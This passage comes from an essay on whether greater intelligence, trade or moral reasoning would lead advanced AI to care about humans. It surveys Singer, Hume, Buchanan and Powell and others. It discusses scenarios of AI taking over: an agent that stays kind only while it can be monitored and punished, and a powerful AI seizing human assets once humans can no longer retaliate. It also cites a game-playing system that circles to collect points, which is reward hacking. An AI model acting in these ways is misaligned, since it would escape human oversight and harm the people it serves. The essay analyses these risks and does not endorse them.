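Agüera y Arcas takes a much longer view in *What Is Intelligence?*. Its tenth chapter, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, presents AI as a "major evolutionary transition", a concept from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, units that could once reproduce independently join into a larger unit and can then reproduce only as part of it. The units divide the work, and new ways to store and transmit information develop to support the whole. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight transitions, including the moves from single cells to animals and from solitary insects to colonies. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution, which he describes as a symbiosis between people and heat engines.

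AI fits the definition only in part. It allows new divisions of labor and new ways to store knowledge. But humans can still reproduce without AI, and AI systems did not start out reproducing independently. Agüera y Arcas allows for some of this when he writes that AI "may represent" another transition and that he expects it to qualify soon.

He thinks people exaggerate the danger that AI will destroy humanity, which he ranks above an asteroid strike but far below nuclear war and climate change. He attributes the fear to picturing intelligence as the pursuit of a single quantity, such as the number of paperclips. But living things have to balance many needs, since an animal that kept eating long after it was full would die. He also argues that intelligence grows when varied minds model one another, and that a world with only one kind of mind would be stupider. He regards domination as a trick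 that lets quarrelsome apes of the same species avoid constant fighting, and sees little reason to expect it between species.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence must be a paperclip maximizer, but it is less reassuring about other kinds of AI. Humans have competing desires and don't maximize any one thing, yet they have driven many species to extinction, usually without wanting to dominate them. The benefits of variety don't guarantee that anyone will preserve it either. Agüera y Arcas gives the example of colonial powers that tried to erase indigenous cultures. He is surely right that no population can grow forever, but he also notes that growth sometimes ends in a mass die-off.

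History offers some encouragement, because older forms of life can survive a transition even if nobody grants them any moral standing. Bacteria still thrive long after some cells merged into more complex ones, and solitary insects still live alongside colonies.

### What happens to the parts

If AI and humanity are merging into a larger whole, it matters what happens to the parts of such wholes. The biological record is discouraging. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer survive on their own. Worker bees mostly leave reproduction to the queen and die defending the hive. Both belong to highly successful partnerships, but natural selection preserved their contributions, and their individual interests, if they have any, mattered only insofar as they affected those contributions.

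Agüera y Arcas cites a similar case from human history. The anthropologist James C. Scott argued that farming devastated people's health and freedom even as it allowed their numbers to grow. Agüera y Arcas adds that nobody would call battery chickens big winners just because so many are packed into a small space. The chickens are a particularly awkward case for Wright, because farmers depend on them for a living and the chickens depend on farmers for food, yet this hasn't gained them much consideration.

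Integration can weaken a worker's ability to bargain for a share of what the group produces, because it can make them more dependent without making them less useful. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 10 inside a group and could live on goods worth 4 outside it. The group has to give the worker at least 4, or the worker will leave. If, after some years inside, the worker has forgotten how to live alone and could get only 1 outside, the group can keep them for a little over 1, even though they still produce 10. Agüera y Arcas notes that city dwellers have already lost the ability to survive alone.

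The best reply is that bodies and beehives are a poor guide to societies, because a cell can't complain or organize. Human beings can notice that they depend on one another, feel sympathy because of it, and refuse to work if others treat them badly. During the twentieth century, workers in many countries formed unions and won a share of the gains from industry, although they were about as dependent on the wider economy as people had ever been. On this view, the biological cases show that integration isn't enough to produce concern. Wright can accept this, because his theory also requires minds that respond to mutual gain in something like the human way.

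The reply works for industrial workers, but even they waited a long time. In the 1810s, when English textile workers called Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods, the factory owners defeated them and laid off as many workers as they could. Agüera y Arcas describes the following century as one of grueling labor in which employers treated people like machines. Workers eventually gained leverage because the factories still needed many of them.

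To keep an AI cooperating, humans would need it to be capable of sympathy, or they would need something they could threaten to withhold. Agüera y Arcas relies mostly on the second, saying that AIs depend on people, and on everything people depend on, even more than we do. That is true while people build the data centers and keep the electricity running. But he also expects robots to take on an enormous range of physical work soon, and a strike by human workers would do much less harm to a machine that could run its own power stations.

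## The case that knowledge and reasoning widen moral concern

If people came to care about strangers because they gained from dealing with them, a machine that gains nothing from humans may have no reason to care about them. Another explanation is that people compared how they treated outsiders with the principles they already accepted, and found that they couldn't defend the difference. This explanation avoids the problem because such reasoning can help a being with nothing to offer as much as it helps a trading partner.

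### Reasons that apply to everyone

Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) gives the best-known version of this argument. Singer starts with animals that help their relatives and return favors, as our ancestors did long before they could reason. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without having to explain why, but once people could talk, they could ask one another for reasons.

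Singer imagines a woman in a tribe who says that she may take nuts other people have gathered, but nobody may take hers. The others ask what makes her case different. She can't say "because it benefits me", since each of them could say the same. A warrior might do better by claiming that good fighters deserve a larger share. He may have chosen this principle only because he fights well, but it commits him to giving as much to anyone who fights equally well, and to taking less himself when he gets old.

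So even selfish people have to give reasons that don't depend on who they are, and those reasons can have consequences they didn't intend. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because someone who steps on to travel a few meters may find it hard to get off before the top. For example, people who cut notches in sticks to keep count didn't know that the same concepts would lead, by strict logic, to square roots and prime numbers.

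But members of a tribe only have to persuade one another, so they could all agree to rob the tribe next door. Singer quotes an ancient Greek epitaph for a man who killed seven enemies and, according to the inscription, brought sorrow to no one on earth. He thinks reasoning eventually leads people to extend their concern beyond the tribe. Someone who accepts that "it benefits me" is no justification within the tribe will come to ask why "it benefits my tribe" should be a justification between tribes. The same question then arises about other species. Singer would extend moral concern to all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel pleasure or pain, but no further, because nothing we do can matter to a thing that feels nothing.

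French inheritance law illustrates the difference between explaining wider moral concern by reasoning and explaining it by mutual gain. At one time, if a German who owned property in France died, the state confiscated it. The revolutionary assembly abolished the rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Napoleonic Code soon limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries granted similar rights, as a theory of mutual gain would predict. In 1819 France dropped that condition too. Singer sees this as a victory of reasoning over reciprocity, but a government might also drop such a condition to attract foreign money, so the case doesn't clearly favor either theory. Animals are a better test because they can't bargain for better treatment. Mutual gain doesn't easily explain why anyone campaigns for them, although farmed animals have gained little from the campaigns.

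Singer expected the standards of "rational, social beings" to tend towards impartiality anywhere, even in a remote galaxy. He added that the constraints on this tendency might be much stronger or weaker than they are for us.

### Getting off the escalator

The word "social" matters because Singer's argument is about how a group whose members must justify themselves to one another would choose its rules. He says that what is rational for an individual is a different question. A machine that didn't need anyone's agreement wouldn't have to give anyone reasons. If AI systems needed one another's agreement but not ours, they would be in the position of Singer's tribe, and humans would be the neighboring tribe. Only the wish to be consistent would then lead them to include us.

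But a member of the tribe could become consistent either by counting the interests of outsiders or by deciding that giving reasons was only ever a way of getting along with the neighbors. Some principles are also impartial in form but still leave people out. Singer acknowledges that customs of this sort have oppressed women and the poor. A superintelligence could likewise sincerely believe that the most capable agents should control all resources, and accept that it would have to give way to anything more capable.

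Singer would ask why anyone should accept that principle. If the answer is that it makes everyone better off, then everyone's interests are the real standard. If the answer is that the machine prefers it, then the machine's preference is one among many. The remaining possibility is that the principle is true regardless of anyone's interests. Singer dismissed this in 1981 because he found the idea of such truths mysterious, but by the 2011 edition he was more open to objective truth in ethics, so he might now need another reason to reject the principle. His reply could still persuade only someone already looking for a standard everyone could accept.

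The philosopher David Hume raised a more basic difficulty in 1739 when he argued that reason can show people how to get what they want but can't give them new desires. Singer answers with the example of contraception. People evolved a desire for sex mainly because sex led to children, and they used reason to have sex without having children. But he admits that contraception still serves a desire people already had. He concludes that we don't really know how far we can overcome the limits evolution has put on our altruism.

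### What education changes

Aaronson cites history as evidence that knowledge changes what people want. Aaronson thinks education has widened people's empathy and led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women, improving people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. Anyone who believes that intelligence and goals are independent in practice would have to deny this and prefer that people with bad values stay ignorant. Aaronson won't accept that, and so rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. If a machine whose goal was to make paperclips mastered moral philosophy in order to deceive us, Aaronson thinks we would need to explain why it never used this learning to question its goal.

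But education may improve people's goals because nearly everyone starts out with some sympathy, and learning about other people's suffering arouses it, much as Lecky thought. A mind without sympathy could learn the same facts and feel nothing. Teachers also make children share and punish them for bullying, so some of the moral benefit of education may come from deliberate training in good behavior rather than from knowledge. If so, the human record is a better argument for training AI carefully than for expecting it to improve by itself.

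Aaronson also describes the Second World War as a large test of the orthogonality thesis. The Allies had refugee physicists of Einstein's generation, the codebreakers and, in his opinion, all the philosophers who wrote clearly. He thinks the Allies won partly because the more moral side attracted smarter and more thoughtful people.

Aaronson's argument has some merit, since a country that persecutes its scientists will lose many of them. But this shows that decency can be useful in a war, not that knowledge made anyone decent, and many of the refugee scientists left because they were Jewish. The Soviet Union, which did much of the fighting, is hard to count as evidence for the moral side, and many educated Germans served the Nazis. Aaronson replies that the Nazi professors were mostly second-rate, but it is easy to judge people's talents more harshly once you know which side they chose.

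### Goals that a machine has to learn

Aaronson suggests that future AI systems might have partial or changeable goals. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show how ethics could then enter through learning. Nobody could write down a complicated goal in full detail. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, and whether a clip still counts if no paper is left for it to hold. A machine would have to work out the answers itself, and Petersen thinks it would do so by looking for the most coherent way to fit all its beliefs and goals together.

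Coherence includes coherence over time. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about a woman, Hortense, who doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she needs to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to plan as if it were cooperating with its future selves.

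Software complicates this picture. Because someone can copy a program or split it in two, there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendant, or between its past self and its ancestor. Petersen argues that the machine would also count its human designers as predecessors and use their purposes to work out its own goal. The designers wanted paperclips to hold paper, so the machine would have a reason to preserve people who have paper to clip. The designers' goals also connect to other people's, and Petersen thinks a machine trying to reconcile all these goals would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

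The argument's weakest step is from understanding a predecessor's purposes to adopting them. Grown children often know exactly what their parents wanted for them and do something else, and nobody thinks they are incoherent. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Even that estimate assumes their goals are complicated enough to need learning. If someone could specify a goal completely in advance, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described object, Petersen says we would still be in serious trouble.

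### Two readings of Rorty

In a 2025 debate, Sumner suggested that an unaligned AI would probably be more ethical than one aligned with its makers' values. According to McCluskey's report of the argument, an AI aligned with Nazi values would have less empathy for Jews than an unaligned AI built by Nazis. Our own culture is probably making moral mistakes too, and a wiser AI might correct some of them. Sumner was mainly arguing against people who are very confident that AI will be disastrous, and casting doubt on that confidence requires much less than showing that AI will be safe.

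Sumner draws on the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who rejected the standard form of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. As McCluskey understands the position Sumner takes from Rorty, moral claims can be true only in a weak sense that depends on a society and its history. The argument still sounds like moral realism, because a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover objective moral facts if they existed.

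The optimism is harder to justify if there is no moral truth beyond what societies come to accept, because an AI that abandons Nazi values needn't end up with better ones by our standards. Sumner could reply that an AI would learn from the writings of many societies, most of which weren't Nazi. McCluskey thinks the example is partly right, but that it probably depends on contradictions within Nazi morality that a careful thinker would have to resolve. A well-informed machine would also reject the Nazis' false beliefs about Jews, which would remove some reasons to hate them but wouldn't give it a reason to care about them.

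Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, also start from Rorty but reach a very different conclusion. Their title comes from Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a huge quilt of many colors, rather than to getting a clearer view of some deep truth. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that unbiased rational agents with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry.

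People disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, rewards for effort, help for those in need or respect for rank. Leibo and colleagues argue that such deep disagreements often persist despite more education and discussion. Societies hold together anyway because they have courts, legislatures and customs that let people live with those they disagree with.

They also doubt that explicit reasoning plays as large a part in moral change as Singer thinks. People learn most norms without knowing their purpose, and can't reliably tell the rules that sustain cooperation from arbitrary ones. If so, reasoning better might not make an agent much better at morality.

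Singer's argument doesn't require people to agree about everything, though. Two people can both count the interests of foreigners and still disagree about whether fairness means equal shares. Leibo and colleagues also accept that better information can settle some disputes, and they want researchers to study whether views converge rather than assume an answer. Their main fear is that one AI, or a coalition that might include humans, will gain overwhelming power. On their view, Sumner's unaligned AI could be dangerous even if its ethics were better than ours, because nobody could restrain it if it made a mistake.

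### Knowing what is right without caring

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might treat others well because doing so is useful, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless people design for it.

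An agent that is kind only because kindness is useful to it will stay kind only while others can monitor, reward and punish it, and humans may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, attributes this point to a talk by Fox, who illustrated it with people's treatment of horses. A disposition to be kind could outlast its usefulness, like the habit of promise-keeping that Bostrom thought an agent might give itself, but the agent would have to acquire it while humans still had something to offer.

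On the third possibility, Fox argued that humans can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so most complex goals are probably incompatible with our welfare. This is a good reason not to choose an AI's goal at random, but AI developers don't choose goals that way. Like the orthogonality thesis, the argument is about which goals are possible and doesn't show which ones an AI is likely to have.

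Cannon, a writer on religion and future technology, agrees that people should engineer benevolence carefully instead of waiting for it to emerge, but he objects that the growth of the animal rights movement shows that concern for others can outlast their usefulness. Fox also thought that a superintelligence wouldn't have the conflicting goals that lead humans to change their values. Cannon replies that even existing programs have competing goals, and he doubts that anything that can't adjust its goals should be called superintelligent.

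In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than any human at moral reasoning. It could write the best ethics papers and still not care about their conclusions. If it wanted only paperclips, changing that goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would have no motive to change, however well it understood the arguments for changing.

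People sometimes revise their deepest goals, so Dung needs to explain why a machine would be different. Dung suggests that our truly final goals are drives such as those for food and air, which we don't revise, but this leaves out most of what people think they live for. Dung's better explanation is that in reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for achieving some result, and the system can become very good at achieving it even if the result is pointless. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to go around in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung admits it is unclear whether developers could train a system with very broad abilities using such a wide range of rewards.

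Some philosophers accept a strong form of moral internalism, which holds that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. If that is true, and if there are objective moral facts, as moral realists believe, then a superintelligence that knew those facts seems bound to have some motivation to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, which studies the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

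Dung replies that internalism only determines what we call a moral judgment. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. That may be correct, but it would not make the machine any less dangerous.

Psychopaths are the obvious human test of this argument. McCluskey takes Sumner's position to imply that psychopaths can't feel empathy because something is missing from their cognition. McCluskey replies that they can feel it but usually don't, unless it serves their goals or someone prompts them to. If that is right, the ability to empathize isn't enough to make someone care. But McCluskey's only evidence of what experts believe is an AI search tool's summary. Dung mentions opposing evidence from the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites psychopaths' cognitive deficits as a sign that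 moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. Railton suggests that a highly capable AI might therefore acquire moral sensitivity as it learned.

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite research indicating that people with psychopathy can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well. Aaronson and Sumner claim only that intelligence and good goals tend to go together, so these cases don't refute them. But people with psychopathy share almost all of their biology with everyone else, and many grew up in the same societies. If people this similar to everyone else can understand moral norms without caring about them, it would be unwise to assume that a machine that understands those norms will care about them.

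### Why the idea is easy to believe

Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered experiments with nearly 4,000 participants in the United Kingdom to test whether ordinary people infer morality from intelligence. In the main studies, participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI.

In an experiment by Myers and Everett, 362 people rated an agent, called Tom or OmegaAI, when it had very low intelligence and again after reading that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. They were told that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent had. On seven-point scales, ratings of the agent's moral understanding rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and by a similar amount for OmegaAI. That is a reasonable inference, since a more intelligent agent should find it easier to learn what people consider wrong. But participants also expected the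 agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, with ratings of this moral motivation rising by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI. Their trust in OmegaAI also rose a lot, while their trust in Tom hardly changed.

Another 365 people rated directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait. They expected it to increase moral understanding and moral motivation in both the human and the AI. They also expected the agent to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they weren't simply assuming a smarter machine would be safe.

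These results help explain why Aaronson's and Sumner's arguments might appeal to people who haven't examined them closely, but they don't establish whether the arguments are sound. Myers and Everett say that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public believes. The inference from capability to morality may even be roughly right for today's AI systems, since there is growing evidence that more capable models agree better with human moral intuitions. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers' safety training. A developer who skipped that training could produce an equally capable but much less moral model.

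## The case that moral inclusion depends on safety and bargaining power

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think people extend moral concern to outsiders mainly when they feel safe. On their view, someone who knows why strangers matter may still refuse to let them in during a plague. Another view, which goes back at least to David Hume, holds that people respect the rights of those who could make trouble for them. On both accounts, wider moral concern depends on conditions that can disappear even while trade and education keep growing.

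### Armor against strangers

Buchanan and Powell propose that people develop exclusive morality, which reserves moral standing for one's own group, when they detect signs that outsiders are dangerous. They compare this to water fleas, some of which grow spines and a helmet only if the water they develop in contains chemical traces of predators. Armor takes energy and slows a flea down, so it is a waste in safe water.

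Outsiders were often a threat to early humans. Groups competed for scarce food and had no markets or treaties to keep the peace between them. Strangers could bring diseases that a group had no resistance to, or join the group and live off other people's work. But early humans also traded over long distances, married into other groups and made alliances, and people who treated every stranger as an enemy would have missed these benefits. Natural selection should therefore have favored people who could be hostile or friendly depending on the circumstances. Buchanan and Powell call this capacity a toggle, though they allow that it may be more like a dial, since moralities can be more or less inclusive.

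Buchanan and Powell expect people to err towards hostility. In the distant past, trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while shunning a harmless one only meant losing a chance to cooperate. Suppose the first mistake does 100 units of harm and the second does 5. It is then better to shun any stranger whose chance of being dangerous is above about 5%, so a well-adapted person would shun many harmless people. They also cite research suggesting that people readily generalize from one violent member of another group to all its members, but don't do the same with good behavior.

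The theory is a reply to "evoconservatives", Buchanan and Powell's term for writers who think evolution made humans too tribal for moral concern to spread much further. If tribalism depends on conditions, people can weaken it by changing those conditions.

### What safety makes affordable

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it will be widespread and stable only where people have largely escaped scarcity, violence and epidemic disease. Buchanan (2020) puts this in evolutionary terms in *Précis*, a summary of a later book. He argues that humans became so good at reshaping their surroundings that they achieved "surplus reproductive success", which let them be generous, without endangering their own survival, to those who could never repay them.

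As evidence, Buchanan and Powell note that the condemnation of slavery and the protection of animals became widespread around the time productivity took off in Britain and western Europe. They also note that racism and xenophobia tend to increase during severe economic downturns, that distrust of other groups grows in war zones and failed states, and that outbreaks of deadly diseases such as Ebola lead people far from the danger to favor harsh policies towards foreigners.

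The timing is the weakest part of this evidence, because mass literacy and governments that listened to public opinion arrived in the same period, and Buchanan and Powell say that British abolitionists needed those too. The evidence from downturns is better, since an economy can collapse in a year while a population's education hardly changes. An awkward case for Buchanan and Powell is that some Jains, Hindus and Buddhists refused to eat animals long before the industrial revolution. They answer that these people may have wanted to escape the cycle of rebirth rather than to spare the animals. That is possible, but many British abolitionists had religious motives as well, and Buchanan and Powell count abolition among the greatest cases of moral progress.

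On this theory, safety makes inclusion possible, but people must also examine and change the norms they follow, using an ability that Buchanan and Powell call "open-ended normativity". In an admiring review of their work, the philosopher Allan Gibbard asks which way norms will change once people examine them, since some changes would make things worse. The theory explains when people are safe enough to listen to an argument like Singer's, but it explains less about why that argument should persuade them.

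### False alarms

People respond to signs of danger, so a false alarm can do as much harm as a real one. In their chapter "Naturalizing Moral Regression", Buchanan and Powell describe two ways leaders who would benefit from hostility can produce it. They can start a conflict that makes life harsh, or persuade people that life is already harsh and that some group is to blame. Comparing the group to rats or germs is particularly effective, because it arouses fear of disease and makes its members seem less than human.

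Leaders can spread such beliefs through the same people and institutions that once spread tolerance. Buchanan and Powell cite a manual that told teachers in Nazi Germany to teach the Golden Rule but make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. They take such propaganda as evidence that people already think human beings as such deserve some consideration, since otherwise nobody would need to convince them that the victims weren't fully human.

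The supposed threat can also come from inside a society. Eugenicists, who wanted to control who had children, calculated how much wealth people with "defective" genes would consume and warned that civilization might collapse. A mistaken fear can also create a real threat. If one country arms because it wrongly believes that its neighbor is hostile, the neighbor may arm in response, and each then has good reason to fear the other.

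Counting imagined threats makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. A rich and peaceful society that turned against a minority would look like a counterexample, but Buchanan and Powell could say that its members felt threatened. Buchanan and Powell reply that falsifiability is no longer the gold standard for judging theories, and that a theory should be judged by how much it helps to explain. A better defense would be to measure how threatened people feel before they turn against anyone, and see whether the fear comes first.

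If the theory is right, some of the greatest dangers to moral progress may be unrelated to people's moral opinions. In a review of Buchanan and Powell, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly point to climate change, which would make much of the world's population less secure and could also lead people to overestimate the danger they face.

### Sauer and Clarke

Sauer (2019) argues in *Butchering Benevolence* that Buchanan and Powell concede most of what they set out to deny, because their theory leaves the evoconservatives right about the places where inclusion matters most. Poor and violent places have the greatest need for people to include outsiders, but according to the theory, people there are least able to do it. A country on the edge of civil war, for example, needs tolerance more than a country at peace but is less able to sustain it.

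This is an objection to the theory's optimism more than to its truth, because a correct theory can have bleak implications. Sauer proposes relying less on sympathy. Human brains have barely changed in 10,000 years, yet people have flown to the moon, because institutions such as science let them pool what they know. Sauer thinks institutions can extend cooperation in the same way. A market gets a baker to feed strangers without caring about them, and elections give ambitious people a reason to serve the majority. Sauer also thinks redirecting disgust is easier than extending sympathy. People can stop finding a minority disgusting fairly quickly, and this may protect the minority as well as affection would.

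The proposal works better for cooperation than for inclusion. Markets serve people who have something to sell or money to spend, and elections reward politicians for pleasing voters, so neither gives anyone much reason to help a being that can't trade or vote. Disgust is easy to redirect, but the propagandists Buchanan and Powell describe took advantage of that.

The philosopher Ellen Clarke makes a different criticism in *The Space Between* (2019), doubting that hostility to outsiders is innate. Buchanan and Powell say it appears in children at about age three, but by then a child has had plenty of time to learn that help usually comes from people who look like its family. Clarke also points out that a water flea's form is fixed for life after a short period of development, and thinks the theory would work better if the response could switch on and off throughout life. If the response is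 set in childhood, a financial crash would do most of its moral damage a generation later, but if it can still switch in adulthood, people could turn against their neighbors within months.

Clarke also complains that the standard story traces morality to men hunting and fighting, and offers an alternative in which it began with mothers who shared the care of helpless infants. In that story, some of the earliest moral concern went to creatures with no power. Clarke thinks this might change Buchanan and Powell's account only a little, because mothers also give care conditionally and can be ruthless towards anyone who seems to threaten a child. In *Reply to Comments*, Buchanan and Powell (2019) mention the neglect of women among their critics' complaints and accept that some of the critics' points are well taken, but maintain that none undermines the book's core thesis.

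### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them. They could have no rights or property, and would have to give up anything we wanted.

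Hume thinks people have rules of justice only where the rules are useful. Two farmers of roughly equal strength both do better if they respect each other's fences than if they sit up all night guarding their own. If one were too weak to take anything from the other, the stronger farmer would gain nothing from the rule.

Hume says this is plainly how humans stand towards animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards Native Americans, and abandoned the restraints of both justice and humanity. His last example is women, whom men in many nations had deprived of all property. He thinks women could usually win a share of men's rights anyway, through persuasion and charm. The remark is patronizing, but in it Hume allows that people who can't threaten anyone can still gain standing because the strong are fond of them.

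Hume distinguishes gentle treatment from justice, and on his account people who can't make trouble don't get rights. A right is worth more than kindness because it still holds when the kindness ends. A kind master may feed a servant well for years and then have a change of heart, and a servant without rights can do nothing about it.

### Votes under threat of revolution

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson turned a similar idea into a formal model in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They wanted to explain why the rich men who governed nineteenth-century European countries gave the vote to poorer men, who would probably tax them. Their answer is that the rich feared revolution. That leaves open why the rich didn't keep all the votes and pay the poor to stay quiet.

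Acemoglu and Robinson answer that a promise by the rich to keep paying the poor would not have been credible. The poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, for instance when a bad harvest or a war brings crowds onto the streets. Once the crowds go home, the rich have no reason to keep paying. The vote solves this problem by giving the poor power that lasts after the unrest ends.

Suppose, for illustration, that a revolution would be worth 50 to the poor over ten years, and that the rich can pay them at most 10 a year. If the poor can threaten a revolution in only one of those years, they can count on only 10 without the vote, so they will revolt. With the vote, they could tax the rich every year for a total of 100, so offering it prevents a revolution. Now suppose the poor are so well organized that they can threaten a revolution in eight of the ten years. They can then expect 80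 without the vote, so the rich can prevent a revolution without giving up power. A group whose threat is nearly permanent may therefore be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a real democracy.

The model fits Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fairly well. Riots had spread through the countryside beforehand, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said openly that he wanted to prevent a revolution. The model fits less well where politicians had other motives, as in 1867, when the two main parties were also competing for the credit. Neither reform required the rich to care about the poor. The poor gained a way to turn a brief advantage into a lasting one, though this works only as long as the strong would lose too much by ignoring the institutions they have agreed to.

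### Reforms for those who could threaten nobody

If power fully explained moral inclusion, groups that could never threaten anyone would gain nothing. The philosopher Philip Kitcher comes close to a power account when he argues that great inequality can't last, because the poor increasingly have access to technology for violent retaliation. Buchanan and Powell reply that the worst-off bear most of the costs of an unequal world, and that exploited people often can't make their exploiters' lives unpleasant enough to bring about change. They also point out that animals have gained some protection, though they can't retaliate. Many countries have banned blood sports, and some have prohibited research on great apes.

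The animal laws count against a crude version of the power account, but they fit Hume's version well. He predicted that creatures who can't resist would get gentle treatment but no rights, which is roughly what most farmed animals have, at best. The law may require a slaughterhouse to limit a cow's pain and fear, but the owner still decides when the cow dies.

People with severe intellectual disabilities are a harder case for Hume, because they have legal rights, and Buchanan and Powell note that many countries spend a lot to uphold these even when money is short. A defender of the power account could answer that disabled people have relatives who vote, and that anyone might one day have a disabled child. But the defender would then have to give up the claim that a group needs power of its own. The group would only need someone with power to care about it, and the relatives' concern doesn't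 depend on what the disabled person can offer or threaten.

Abolition is mixed evidence for this view. Enslaved people couldn't vote in Britain, and campaigners worked hard to arouse sympathy for them. Buchanan and Powell describe how antislavery societies sent artists onto slave ships under false pretenses to draw the conditions below deck. But enslaved people also rebelled, and Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery in most of the empire less than two years after a large uprising in Jamaica. Sympathy and fear both favored abolition, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

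### Trade or seize

A simple calculation shows when the strong have a selfish reason to leave the weak in possession of what they own. Suppose that a stronger party can trade with a weaker one and gain g in every period. It values a gain in the next period at only a fraction d of the same gain now, because it is impatient or because the relationship might end. A gain two periods away is then worth d² as much, and so on. If trade continues indefinitely, its total value is

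g + gd + gd² + … = g/(1 − d).

The stronger party could instead seize the other's assets, which are worth V to it. This would end the trade, and the stronger party would lose c through the fighting, any later retaliation, and reduced business with others who stop trusting it. A purely selfish party will therefore trade if g/(1 − d) is greater than V − c.

Suppose g is 10 and d is 0.9, so that trade is worth 10/0.1, or 100. If V is 150 and c is 80, seizing is worth 70 and the stronger party trades. If a new weapon cuts c to 20, seizing is worth 130 and the stronger party attacks, even though the weaker party has as much to offer as before. With trade worth 100 and V at 150, peace holds only while c is above 50.

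Patience favors peace only if trade yields more per period than the seized assets would. A higher d makes trade more valuable, and at a d of 0.95, trade is worth 200, compared with 130 from seizing. But the 130 assumes that V is fixed, and assets such as land also produce benefits in every period. Suppose V is 150 because the land would yield the stronger party 15 a period. At a d of 0.95, the land's value rises to 300. Even after subtracting 80 for losses from the conflict, seizing is worth 220, which is more than the 200 from trade. When the assets yield more per period than trade, a more patient agent is more willing to accept the one-time losses of a war.

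This comparison leaves out the weaker party's ability to hide or destroy its assets, which would lower V. It also assumes that the stronger party knows all the numbers. A ruler who underestimates c may start a war that benefits nobody.

### What intrinsic concern adds

Instrumental concern doesn't change this calculation, because its benefits are already included in g and c. Intrinsic concern adds a new term. Suppose the weaker party would be worse off by 300 if the stronger party seized its assets instead of trading, and the stronger party counts each unit of that loss as w units of its own. Seizing is then worth V − c − 300w to the stronger party. With c at 20, this is less than the 100 from trade as long as w is above 0.1, so a stronger party that cared about the weaker one slightly more than a tenth as much as about itself would trade rather than seize.

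As the weaker party becomes less useful, it needs more concern from the stronger party to be safe. If it has nothing to trade and can't fight back, then g and c are both zero, and w has to be above 0.5 to protect it. Even real concern can be too weak to prevent seizure. If the assets were worth 1,500 to a stronger party that gained 10 a period from trade and could seize them at a cost of 20, then w would have to be above 4.6, which means caring about the weaker party more than four times as much as about itself. A firm rule against taking what belongs to others would give better protection, because an agent that really follows such a rule does so however much the assets are worth.

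Buchanan and Powell's theory and Hume's imply opposite effects when one side becomes much stronger. The stronger side has less to fear, so its concern for the weaker side may grow, but it also has less to lose from taking what it wants. Wolves have experienced both effects. People with guns and poison killed them off across much of Europe and North America, then began to protect them once too few were left to be much of a threat. In the example, if c falls from 80 to 20 while w rises from 0 to 0.05, seizing is worth 115 and the stronger party attacks. If w rises to 0.15, seizing is worth only 85 and the peace holds. The weaker side survives only if the stronger side's concern grows fast enough to make up for the weaker side's loss of power. An AI would become kinder as it faced less danger only if it had something like the human response to threat.

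## The case that moral progress is partly an error in reading history

Wright, Singer, and Buchanan and Powell disagree about what made the moral circle grow, but all think it has grown. In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern suspects that the growth is partly an illusion, because people who write about moral progress count the beings that modern societies have let into the circle and overlook the ones they have dropped. If so, there may be much less of a trend to explain or to extend to AI.

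### Beings that lost their standing

In ancient Greece, the gods mattered more than almost anyone. Cities consulted oracles on affairs of state, and when a messenger reported that the god Pan had complained of neglect, his city made amends. Today even religious people rarely let a god's wishes stop a profitable building project. Gwern notes that construction in Iceland may pause for the sake of elves but then goes ahead.

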